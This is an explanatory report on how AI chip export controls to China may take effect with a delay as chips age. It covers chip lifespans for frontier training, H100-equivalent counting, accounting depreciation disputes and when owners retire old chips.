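# Chip depreciation, stockpiling and the delayed effect of AI chip export controls

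## What the chip controls restrict and why their effect may come late

An export control on AI chips forbids companies to ship certain processors to a named country without a government licence. The United States has applied such controls to China since 2022 to hold back the country's progress in artificial intelligence, and has revised them several times. The controls cover only new shipments, so Chinese companies can keep using the chips they already own, which work for years. The controls therefore have little effect at first, but their effect grows as those chips age and the rest of the world installs newer ones. It may shrink again if China learns to make enough chips of its own.

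Supporters of the controls cited this delay in early 2025, when they had to explain why Chinese AI models were so good more than two years after the first ban. The argument is plausible but also convenient, since anyone can defend a policy with no visible effect by saying that the effect has yet to come. Whether the argument holds depends on how fast chips lose their usefulness, how fast the world adds new ones, and what the controlled country can obtain in the meantime.

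### AI chips and how to count them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of that arithmetic consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, which can be split into many small calculations that a chip does at the same time. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, explain that this is why graphics processors, originally meant for drawing images, suit AI better than the general-purpose processor of an ordinary computer. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, began adding special circuits for grid arithmetic in 2017. An accelerator also needs fast memory beside the processor to keep it supplied with numbers, and fast links to other accelerators, because a large model trains on thousands of chips at once. American regulators have at various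 times restricted chips based on their speed, links and memory.

Countries own mixtures of old and new chips, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). A chip's value in H100e is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of one H100, the Nvidia chip that set the standard in 2023. A thousand chips that each run at half the H100's speed equal 500 H100e.

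The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a convenient unit, but it hides many differences between chips. A commentary in The Wire China puts the H100's computing performance at 6.7 times that of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, so an H20 counts as about 0.15 H100e. Yet the H20 is a strong chip for work that involves more fetching of numbers from memory than multiplying them, such as running a model over very long documents, as the policy researchers Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang pointed out in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The unit overstates the H800, another Nvidia chip for China, which counts as a full H100e although it exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The unit also counts idle chips the same as busy ones.

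The H100e measure leaves out memory, and this omission also matters more over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory speed took more than three years to double. A country that replaces old chips with new ones will therefore see its H100e total rise faster than its capacity for memory-heavy work.

An export control limits a country's flow of compute, the new capacity it adds in a given period, but what the country can do with AI depends on its stock, all the capacity it has in working order. Suppose a country holds 100 of the world's 1,000 units of compute when a control stops all its purchases. Its flow share, meaning its fraction of the world's new additions, drops to zero at once, but its stock share is still 10 per cent. If the rest of the world adds 1,000 units over the next year, the country's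 stock share falls to 5 per cent, even if none of its chips fail. If the rest of the world adds only 100 units, the share is still above 9 per cent a year later. How quickly the control reduces the country's stock share therefore depends on the turnover rate, the world's yearly additions divided by its stock, which is 1.0 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

### The rules from 2022 to April 2025

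The first restriction came by letter on 26 August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for "any future export" to China of the A100, then its leading data-centre chip, and the forthcoming H100 (company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware, *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*, 2022). A general rule followed on 7 October. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022) explained its purpose on behalf of the Commerce Department, saying that the United States would no longer settle for a relative advantage in such technologies and would seek "as large of a lead as possible". Most licence applicants faced a presumption of denial. The last day to ship computers containing the controlled chips without a licence was 21 October.

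The rule had a gap because it covered a chip only if the chip passed both 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 gigabytes per second for sending data to other chips. Nvidia left the processors almost unchanged, slowed the links to 400 gigabytes per second or less, and sold the results to China as the A800 and the H800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* reasonably calls this "legal circumvention". According to The Wire China's commentary, the Commerce Department noticed the mistake within a month but didn't correct it until October 2023.

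For a time, Chinese companies could arguably buy a better chip under the ban than before it. Before the ban, the best Nvidia chip on sale in China was the A100, which has roughly a third of the H100's speed. By the spring of 2023 Chinese companies could lawfully buy the H800, which matches the H100 except in its links to other chips and some high-precision arithmetic that AI hardly uses. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, the H800 was on sale for nearly seven months before Washington blocked it. The A800 had been on sale for about a year.

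In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, dropped the test for link speed. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old threshold for computing speed or a new one for performance density, which relates speed to the area of the chip. The A800 and H800 therefore needed licences. Within weeks Nvidia responded with three weaker chips, including the H20, a version of the H100 with fewer cores but good memory (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). In December 2024 the government restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor, but finished H20s containing HBM remained legal to sell.

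Nvidia could export the H20 without a licence until 9 April 2025, when the US government told the company that this chip needed one too. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended that month, and could not ship another $2.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). The new requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, so the controls now applied to features that a count in H100e leaves out. The government has since partly relaxed its position, licensing some H20s from August 2025 and small numbers of the more powerful H200 from February 2026.

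Chips that had already arrived in China stayed with their owners throughout. The 2022 rule required licences for exports, re-exports from third countries and transfers within China, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022). A Chinese company could therefore need a licence to pass its A100s to another Chinese company, but not to keep running them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) states that existing export licences stayed valid until they expired. Nvidia could not have recalled the chips either. It told investors in May 2026 that it has no physical control of its products after sale. investingLive's *US Commerce Department moves to block Nvidia and AMD chip flows* (2026) reported that guidance from the same month on Chinese companies' overseas units also let data centres keep using and servicing the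 chips they had installed.

Grandfathered chips are those that an owner bought lawfully before a control covered them and is allowed to keep. Each tightening of the rules created a new batch: A100s in 2022, A800s and H800s in 2023, and H20s in 2025.

### The delayed-effect claim

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model nearly as good as the best American ones, and many commentators took it as proof that the controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might even be speeding up China's AI development by forcing its engineers to get more out of limited hardware.

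Heim and Huang replied that the verdict was premature. They wrote that real restrictions on AI chips had begun only in October 2023, because the H800s DeepSeek trained on performed about as well for its purposes as the H100s on sale in America. China was still running data centres from before the restrictions, with tens of thousands of chips each, while American companies were building data centres for hundreds of thousands. The controls would be tested when the Chinese data centres needed upgrading or expansion. This argument assumed controls that worked perfectly, and Heim and Huang said the existing ones did not, citing loopholes in the rules and credible reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China.

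The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank in favour of the controls, argued in *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (30 January 2025) that a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and deliver, so a threshold set at the H100's level in 2023 would shut China out of more and more computing power over time. Chinese companies could make do with older chips for a while by writing cleverer software or paying larger electricity bills. But as the stockpiled chips "begin to age and need replacing", the American lead would become clear and compound. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the commentary carried by The Wire China, argued in early February that DeepSeek's success exposed gaps in the early rules and did not show that controls cannot work.

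The two January texts emphasize different mechanisms, though they sound alike. The Foundation for American Innovation stresses decay, in which Chinese chips wear out or fall behind and nothing comparable replaces them. Heim and Huang put more weight on dilution, in which Chinese chips may work well for a decade but become a small share of a much larger world total. Decay takes as long as the chips last, but dilution can be quick if the world is building chips quickly. Neither text gives a date when the gap should be widest, so the claim is hard to refute as it stands.

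The delayed effect of the controls depends on old chips losing their usefulness. A chip may break, use electricity that costs more than its output is worth, or still run well but be too slow to train the newest models. These can happen at different ages.

The rest of the world has to keep adding chips, and better ones. The evidence on quality is strong. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that, under the rules in force in early 2025, the best Nvidia chip available in the United States by the end of that year had 23.6 times the processing performance of the best one Nvidia could freely export to China. Their measure counts very low-precision arithmetic, which an 8-bit measure like H100e leaves out, so the gap in H100e is smaller but still large. The quantity of chips added depends on how much companies outside China keep spending.

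The claim also assumes that the controlled country cannot replace the chips it loses. China could turn to its own factories, licensed imports, smuggling, or remote access, which means renting chips in other countries over the internet. Its domestic output was small when the argument began. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had a production capacity equal to 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, and that this would fall to 2.2 per cent in 2027 because Nvidia would grow faster. The estimate does not cover smuggled or rented chips, and a country that cannot build accelerators may still be able to use many of them.

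Finally, compute has to matter for what AI systems can do. The American officials who wrote the controls believed that it did because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers train them with more computation. In July 2025, AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concluded that the chip controls had not seriously slowed improvements in the quality of Chinese models, although the gap in hardware might still grow. Heim and Huang had already addressed this kind of finding, arguing that controls have trouble stopping any single training run and do more damage to the work around it. AI companies typically spend 60 to 80 per cent of their compute on running models for users and on related work such as generating training data, so a shortage would show there first.

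The consequences depend on which of these conditions fails. If old chips last much longer than people expected, China's share would still fall through dilution, but by less. If China finds enough new chips, its share would stop falling and begin to recover, and the date when it turns is the lowest-share date. If compute matters less than the officials thought, the share could fall as predicted but make little difference.

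### Why the date matters for a takeoff

A takeoff is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research and capabilities rise much faster than before. Those systems run on chips, so a country's stock of compute when a takeoff begins could determine how much of the speed-up it gets.

That makes the date of the largest gap important. If a takeoff comes soon after a control, the controlled country enters it with most of its old share. If it comes near the lowest-share date, the country enters at its weakest, and if it comes a decade later, domestic factories may have closed much of the gap. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* (2025) treats whether to expect transformative AI within two to three years or in a decade or more as the most important question about the policy. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration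 may be right* accepts that a blockade might have made sense if AI far beyond human ability were imminent and needed chips that only America had. But a blockade takes time to work, and the sooner such AI arrives, the more of the controlled country's old stock of chips will still be running.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think* is pessimistic about chip production policies, arguing that they come too late if AI timelines are short, and that if timelines are long, the race depends on who gets more benefit out of AI. After readers objected, the author conceded that export controls probably would matter, because a ban on sales changes the flow of chips immediately, whereas a new factory takes years to build.

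In January 2025, the Foundation for American Innovation said that the controls had not yet had a chance to take full effect. In the same text, it expected the turning point in AI capability to fall between 2025 and 2027, but it did not mention the timing problem this creates. If both claims were right, the decisive period began while Chinese companies were still running largely on chips they had bought legally, and the case for the controls depends on how much ground China lost in the two or three years that followed.

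## How long an AI chip stays useful for frontier work

A processor does not slow down with age, so an A100 made in 2020 is as fast now as it was then, provided nothing in it has broken. But developers of the largest models plan their training runs around newer chips, and at some point an older chip no longer justifies the space and electricity it would need in such a run. This is technical obsolescence. It is distinct from physical failure and from the fall in a chip's resale value, which can begin as soon as a successor goes on sale. A technically obsolete chip may still be useful for less demanding work for years.

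### Measuring the frontier lifespan

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models and hardware, has measured how long chips stay in use for frontier training. It counts a model as a frontier model if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was published. It measures a chip's frontier lifespan from the chip's release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. After leaving out consumer graphics cards, Epoch had 149 frontier models and 14 chip designs.

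Some of those designs might still be used for new frontier models, so Epoch excluded any that had been used for one in the previous seven months, which left twelve. It chose seven months because, on chips from Nvidia's V100 (2017) onwards, 95 per cent of the gaps between consecutive frontier models on the same design were no longer than that.

The five chip designs from the V100 onwards had a median frontier lifespan of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. The seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years, with a range of 0.6 to 3.7. Epoch gives more weight to the newer group because large-scale industrial training began with the V100. Developers trained an average of 9.3 frontier models on each newer design, compared with 2.1 on each older one.

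Five designs are a very small sample, and one unusual chip could shift the median by months. The figures also run slightly long because developers often publish a model weeks or months after training it, so Epoch calls them a weak upper bound. Other errors could make them too long or too short. Epoch could not identify the hardware behind 24 frontier models and judged that nine of them might affect the results. The figures also leave out designs still in use, which excludes any chip that is lasting unusually long.

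Nvidia released new data-centre generations in 2017, 2020, 2022 and 2024, so 3.9 years is about two generations at the recent pace. "A few generations" is therefore a high estimate of how long a chip stays at the frontier. Chips last longer in less demanding work. When Epoch repeated the analysis for all notable models, a much wider group, at least one design was still in use 6.5 years after its release. The median for that group was only 2.1 years because it included unpopular chips that developers soon abandoned.

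A chip's frontier lifespan is counted from the release of its design, so companies that buy it later get fewer years of frontier use. The A100 came out in May 2020. Chinese companies that bought A100s just before the August 2022 ban had missed more than two years of its frontier lifespan, and if the A100 matched the median, that lifespan ended around the spring of 2024. The H800 shares the H100's 2022 design, so the H800s that China bought before October 2023 reach the median age in 2026.

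These dates are probably too early for China. The developers in Epoch's data moved to new chips because they could buy them, and a company that can't will train on its old ones for longer. Its models may no longer make the top ten, however, because the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, Epoch AI estimates. At that rate, a cluster that trained one year's largest model in 100 days would need about 500 days to train the next year's.

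At that rate the largest training run grows about 530-fold in 3.9 years. Better chips explain little of this growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chip doubled every 1.32 years, about an eightfold gain over the same period. Most of the rest came from using far more chips and running them for longer. A stockpile therefore stops being useful for frontier training mainly because it stops growing. Replacing every old chip with a new one would make up only a small part of the difference.

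### What newer chips do better

The table compares four Nvidia chips, with peak speeds given in trillions of operations per second. The B300's 8-bit and 4-bit speeds and its power come from Del Sozzo and colleagues, whose data end with that chip. The memory figures for the H100 and B200, and the B200's 4-bit speed, come from *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a reference page by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The other figures follow Nvidia's specifications.

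| Chip | Year | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 624 (integers only) | – | 80 | 2.0 | 400 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 80 | 3.35 | 700 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 180 | 8.0 | 1,000 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 14,000 | up to 288 | 8.0 | 1,100 |

(The 4-bit column covers floating-point numbers, the kind that most AI work uses.)

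A B300 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The 4-bit column shows a much larger gain because Nvidia got much of its extra speed by using shorter numbers, which need less circuitry and memory. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed, but the B300's 4-bit speed is about 3.1 times its 8-bit speed.

An older chip can store a model in 4-bit numbers to save memory, but if it has no circuits for that format, it must convert the numbers before multiplying them. A comparison in SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* suggests how much this affects cost. Generating text with the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 cost 2.71 to 2.95 times as much on an H200 (an H100 with more memory) using 4-bit integers as on a B200 using Nvidia's own 4-bit format. On the same B200 using 4-bit integers, it cost 2.45 to 2.74 times as much as with Nvidia's format. Most of the B200's cost advantage therefore disappeared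 when it used the same format as the H200.

This source of progress will run out. Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that number formats can keep getting shorter, and a format with one or two bits can represent few of the values a model needs. If they are right, chips bought in the late 2020s may stay competitive for longer than those bought in 2020.

In the best chips, memory size and speed have doubled roughly every 2.7 years, more slowly than arithmetic speed. Memory size often sets a threshold for whether a server can hold a whole model. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's analysis, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta that needs about 1,053 gigabytes of memory in 16-bit form. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so its owner must compress the model or split it between servers. A server with eight H200s can hold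 the whole model.

Links between chips have a similar effect. In an H100 server, the fastest links typically join eight chips, while Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack joins 72 B300-generation chips closely enough to work almost as one machine. H100 owners can connect thousands of chips through an ordinary data-centre network, but data moves much more slowly between servers than within one.

Energy efficiency matters most where a data centre cannot get more power. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the best chips' 16-bit speed per watt doubled every 1.57 years, while their memory speed per watt doubled every 3.92 years. Based on the table, a B300 does about 1.45 times as many 8-bit operations per watt as an H100 and 2.6 times as many as an A100. These gains are smaller than the gains in speed per chip because the newer chips also draw more power.

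High prices for new chips can keep old ones competitive. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, judged that the H100 was a poor improvement on the A100 per dollar of total cost because Nvidia had raised the price so much. Older chips are also better for some work. The 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips, which matters for scientific simulation, peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since.

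### Why ageing depends on the task

A language model answers a request in two stages. It first processes the whole input, handling many words at once, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits this stage. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chip must read the model's parameters from memory again for each token, so memory speed usually limits this stage.

To write each token for a single user, a chip must read the whole model from memory. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so with a 70-gigabyte model it can write at most about 48 tokens per second. An H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, but it can write up to about 57 tokens per second because, by Nvidia's specifications, it reads 4,000 gigabytes per second. The H20 is slower than the H100 when it processes long new inputs, or when it serves so many users at once that arithmetic becomes the bottleneck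 again.

According to Wing VC, the H200 has the same processor as the H100 but serves a 70-billion-parameter Llama model up to 1.9 times as fast. Even so, both chips count the same when measured in H100-equivalents (H100e).

Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an Inference Performance Index, which rates chips for inference (running trained models) by their memory and their communication with other chips as well as by operations per second. The reason for the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, is that a new chip's gains in inference can be much larger than its gain in raw speed.

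In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with data on chip sales. Li found that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, writing code or using other software as it goes, grew 4.6 times in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times.

Agentic work is hard on old chips because it can require a lot of memory. A model stores intermediate results for all the text it has read and written, which can take up a great deal of space in a long task. SemiAnalysis explained in August 2026 that such tasks strain the fast memory beside the processor and require operators to move data efficiently between machines. Newer systems have more of that memory and better links between machines. Agentic tasks also reuse most of their earlier text, so the chip does much less arithmetic, and counting operations leaves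 out much of what limits the work.

Li's two growth rates allow a rough estimate of how far ahead the new chips are. If the world began the year with one unit of each kind of capacity and no chips left service, it added 1.6 units of 8-bit compute and 3.6 units of agentic capacity over the year. Each H100e of new chips therefore provided about 2.25 times as much agentic capacity as an H100e of installed chips. A country whose stock did not change that year would have kept 38 per cent of its former share of world compute, but only 22 per cent of its former share of agentic capacity. The exact gap depends on the workload the index assumes, and a country with many H20s would do better than one with many A100s.

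Old chips are losing their usefulness fastest in a kind of inference that AI companies increasingly depend on, which supports Heim and Huang's expectation that a shortage would affect the running of models first. Epoch AI also expects any general shortage of compute to be worst for agents with long contexts.

Better software lets an older chip such as the A100 do more useful work each year, even as newer chips leave it further behind. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, and it expects small models soon to match today's best. These software gains may matter more to a country that wants a certain ability, such as good translation or competent coding help, but the widening gap between old and new chips is what counts in a race to have the most capable systems.

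### Can many old chips replace a few new ones?

Three old chips can do the work of one new one if the work divides well enough among them. In that case, technical obsolescence only means paying more for electricity.

Training a frontier model is a hard case. Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, by Epoch AI's estimate. The number of chips needed to repeat that run is

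chips = total operations ÷ (peak speed × fraction of peak achieved × seconds of training)

If the run lasted 100 days and achieved 40 per cent of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, it would need about 464,000 A100s drawing 186 megawatts, 146,000 H100s drawing 102 megawatts, or 64,000 B300s drawing 71 megawatts. These power figures cover only the chips. If the developer could do the whole run in 8-bit arithmetic, 32,000 B300s and 35 megawatts would be enough. The A100 would gain little because it has no 8-bit floating-point circuits.

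Finding and connecting 464,000 old chips is a much bigger obstacle than the electricity bill. A100s would need 2.6 to 5.3 times as much power as B300s, which a rich company or a determined government could pay for. A Chinese data centre from before the restrictions, with perhaps 50,000 A100s, would need more than two and a half years for this run, and by then the frontier would have advanced by a factor of about 60.

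Joining several such centres would shorten the run but lower its efficiency. Groups of chips usually work on different portions of the training data and regularly combine their results. With more groups, each has less to calculate between exchanges but about as much to exchange, so the chips spend more time waiting. The assumed efficiency of 40 per cent would then be too high, and the owner would need still more chips. A larger cluster also breaks down more often. If every chip fails at the same rate, a cluster of 464,000 A100s would have about seven times as many breakdowns in a given period as one of 64,000 B300s.

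Older chips fall further behind in measured inference comparisons than in the training arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *GPU comparison* compares the GB300 NVL72 rack with the H200 at three service speeds. From the slowest speed to the fastest, each chip in the rack produced 11.6, 18.7 and 16.9 times as many tokens per second as an H200. Based on H100e, the ratio would be only a little over two.

An owner would therefore need about 830 to 1,350 H200s to match one 72-chip rack. Based on the power figures implied by the same data, the rack uses about 0.15 megawatts and the H200s would use 1.4 to 2.3 megawatts. SemiAnalysis puts the H200's cost per token at 6 to 10 times that of the rack. This gap is smaller than the gap in output because the H200 is cheaper to run per hour, and it would be smaller still for an owner who paid for the chips years ago.

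Specifications can fail to show such differences even between closely related hardware. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares the GB300 rack with its immediate predecessor, the GB200, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a very large Chinese model. Based on specifications, the GB300 should have done at most 1.25 times as much work per dollar. In tests it did up to 2.31 times as much, because its larger memory allowed an arrangement of the model that would not fit in the older rack. When a job depends on meeting a threshold like this, adding older chips one by one is a poor substitute for using newer ones.

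Nvidia, which sells the new chips and benefits from a large gap, reports a bigger one. It cites a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that replays the work of real coding agents and counts how many a system can serve per megawatt. Nvidia says the GB300 rack supported up to 20 times as many agents as the H200. SemiAnalysis's figures for tokens per megawatt imply a gap of 10 to 15 times. The tests differ, but both show a gap far larger than the H100e would suggest.

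Old chips do best on work that splits into many small, separate jobs. A company can use them to run smaller models, test research ideas at modest scale or generate training data overnight, when nobody is waiting for an answer. The machines hardly need to communicate, and a failure stops one job instead of thousands of chips. The old chips still use more electricity for the same output. In SemiAnalysis's comparison, the H200 used almost ten times as much even at the slowest speed of service, where its disadvantage was smallest.

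How much that matters depends on what else the owner could do with the power. An American company that has run out of electricity at a site has a strong reason to replace its H100s with B300s. A Chinese company that cannot buy B300s but has power to spare can keep its A100s and H800s running long after an American competitor would have replaced them.

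## Accounting lives, resale prices and when owners retire chips

Public arguments about how long AI chips last tend to mix up three measures. The accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads a chip's purchase price in its books. The market price is what someone else would pay to buy or rent the chip today. The service life is how long the owner keeps the chip in use. Only the service life directly affects a country's stock of compute, but investors have focused mostly on the other two.

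The three can differ widely for a single chip. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, follows an H100 that a company bought in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. With a six-year accounting life, the company had written off a third of that price after two years. By then the chip had earned about $50,000 after running costs, more than its purchase price. Its rent had fallen by more than half, from over $8 an hour, though it still worked as well as when it was new.

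### The dispute over accounting lives

A company that buys a server spreads the price as an expense over the server's assumed life. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to expenses over a four-year life and $5,000 a year over eight. Assuming a longer life therefore raises reported profit without any physical change to the chip.

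The largest cloud companies all lengthened the accounting lives of their servers in the early 2020s. According to figures from The Economist in *Depreciation* (2025), a post on DSHR's Blog, Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did the same in 2023. Amazon and Oracle went from five to six in 2024. Meta went from five to five and a half in January 2025, which cut its depreciation for that year by $2.92 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

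Amazon did the opposite in the same month, cutting the life of some servers and network equipment from six years back to five. In its annual report, Amazon (2026) attributed the change to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, and put the extra depreciation for 2025 at $1.4 billion. It also took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it had decided to retire early.

Critics thought even five years was too long. Jim Chanos, an investor who bets on falling share prices, wrote in July 2025 that if Meta's AI chips lasted two to three years, most of its profits were "materially overstated". Michael Burry, who became famous for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, also argued for a lifespan of two to three years. In November he called assuming longer lives one of the most common frauds of the modern era. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports his estimate that big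 technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Ma also reported three replies from the research firm Alpine Macro. The firm argued that better software had made the five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as at launch, that demand for running models was growing and this work often doesn't need the newest chips, and that Chinese buyers, including those on the black market, would support demand for older chips. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) defended the accounting itself. Under American and international rules, a useful life is the time a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies with different replacement plans can honestly give the same machine different lives.

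Much of the disagreement comes from using different tests of when a chip is obsolete. Fortune (2026) reported that Brightman, an analyst, considers a chip obsolete once its revenue no longer covers the cost of buying it, running it and tying up capital in it. That is a sensible test of whether the chip was a good investment. But switching the chip off doesn't recover the purchase price, so a chip can fail Brightman's test in its third year and still be worth running in its tenth.

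The accounting figures are therefore a poor guide to how fast a country's stock shrinks. They also cover servers and network equipment in general, not just AI chips.

### How long cloud companies keep chips running

Cloud companies announce when they will stop renting out old chips, so their notices give some of the best public evidence on service lives. Microsoft set 30 September 2025 as the general retirement date for machines with V100 chips on its Azure cloud, but extended it to between February and June 2026 in some regions. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* counts this as about 7.5 years of service. The general retirement date was more than eight years after Nvidia unveiled the V100 in May 2017.

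Microsoft has told Azure customers in China that V100 machines in one region will stay available until 30 June 2027, ten years after the chip was unveiled, though its global notice still lists June 2026 for that region. Microsoft advises customers elsewhere to move mainly to H100s, but in China it mainly suggests the A10, a smaller chip with 24 gigabytes of memory. One region is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that owners keep old chips longer when they can't get good new ones.

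Google kept the P100, the V100's predecessor, on its cloud for almost nine years. AIwire's *Google Joins Rush to Nvidia Cloud GPUs* (2017) dates its first appearance there to 21 September 2017, and Google Cloud's *NVIDIA P100 end of support* gives 15 September 2026 as its last day. Microsoft retired its P100 machines three years earlier, in August 2023. How long a chip stays in service evidently depends on its owner as well as on the chip.

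These lives are roughly twice the median frontier lifespan of 3.9 years, or longer. They may overstate how long a typical chip stayed in the fleet, because a closing date applies to the last machines and the company may have removed most of the others years before. But a chip that leaves a large cloud may keep working for someone else.

Companies that benefit from long chip lives report that their old chips are still heavily used. According to Alpine Macro, Google was running seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, at full utilization in late 2025. Blockworks' *Friday charts* reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said A100s the company had shipped six years earlier were also running at full utilization.

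### When it pays to switch a chip off

An owner should keep a chip running while

V > C + P

where V is the value of the chip's output per hour, C is the cost of its power, space and upkeep, and P is the profit that a newer chip would earn in the same slot, after its own running costs and purchase price. A slot is whatever the data centre is short of, usually electricity. The old chip's purchase price does not appear. P is zero if the owner can't obtain newer chips, or has enough power and space to run them alongside the old ones.

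An owner with ten A100s, no spare power and the freedom to buy Nvidia's B200 could run four B200s in their place on the same chip power. Zeoli found A100s renting for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour in September 2026 and put the cash cost of running one at about $0.40 an hour, nearly all of it for space. At the midpoint rent of $1.30, the ten A100s bring in $13.00 an hour and cost about $4.00 to run.

The B200 rented for $6.75 an hour that month, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report based on Ornn's price index. Four of them would bring in $27.00 an hour. A B200 cost around $50,000 at release, according to an estimate on DSHR's Blog. If the owner rents it out 70 per cent of the time for five years, that comes to $1.63 per rented hour, or $6.52 for four. If power and space again cost $4.00, the four B200s would earn a profit of $16.48 an hour. The owner should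 therefore retire the A100s, because their $13.00 is less than the $4.00 for power and space plus the $16.48 the B200s would earn.

An owner with the same A100s and plenty of power, but no way to buy B200s, should keep the A100s in service, because P is zero and $13.00 exceeds $4.00. The table also includes a power-limited owner of ten H100s, which draw as much power as seven B200s and rented for $3.28 each on the same index.

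| Dollars per hour | Ten A100s, no spare power, B200s available | Ten H100s, no spare power, B200s available | Ten A100s, spare power, no B200s available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of output (V) | 13.00 | 32.80 | 13.00 |
| Running costs (C) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Profit from B200s in the same slot (P) | 16.48 | 31.83 | 0 |
| Better choice | Replace | Replace, narrowly | Keep |

The H100 result is sensitive to the cost of a B200. If a B200 costs more than about $63,000, including installation and financing, the owner does better to keep the H100s. Replacing A100s is worthwhile unless that cost exceeds about $107,000. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two to three years before, in some cases through 2028. Many owners evidently saw no better use for the slots, or could not get the newer chips in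 time.

Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, expected the opposite. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, written in December 2025, he argued that once Nvidia's Blackwell generation (which includes the B200) was plentiful, the owner of a data centre short of power could not justify running H100s at any rental price. This is the effect of the P term, and his reasoning holds for an owner who can fill every slot with new chips. But he also thought that rents of $2.10 for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100 barely covered running costs, whereas by Zeoli's estimate those rents were at least three times running costs.

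For the owner who can't buy, the margin between rent and running cost could last a long time. Zeoli calculates that A100 rents have fallen about 18 per cent a year since 2020. At that rate, they would take about six years to fall from $1.30 to the running cost of $0.40. That would be in 2032, when the A100 will be twelve years old and some of the chips will have broken. Electricity makes up only about five cents of the running cost, so even a large rise in power prices would not bring the date much closer.

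Some customers are already making long commitments to old chips. In August 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs to 2029. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that an A100 rented for five years costs 80 per cent as much per hour as one rented for a month, compared with 60 per cent for the H100. These estimates are not binding offers, but they imply that the steepest fall in the A100's price is over.

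### How scarcity made old chips dearer

A chip usually becomes cheaper when its successor arrives. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joked in March 2025 that once Blackwell chips were shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the generation that includes the H100. Rents did fall for a while, and SemiAnalysis' index of one-year H100 contracts was down to $1.70 an hour in October 2025.

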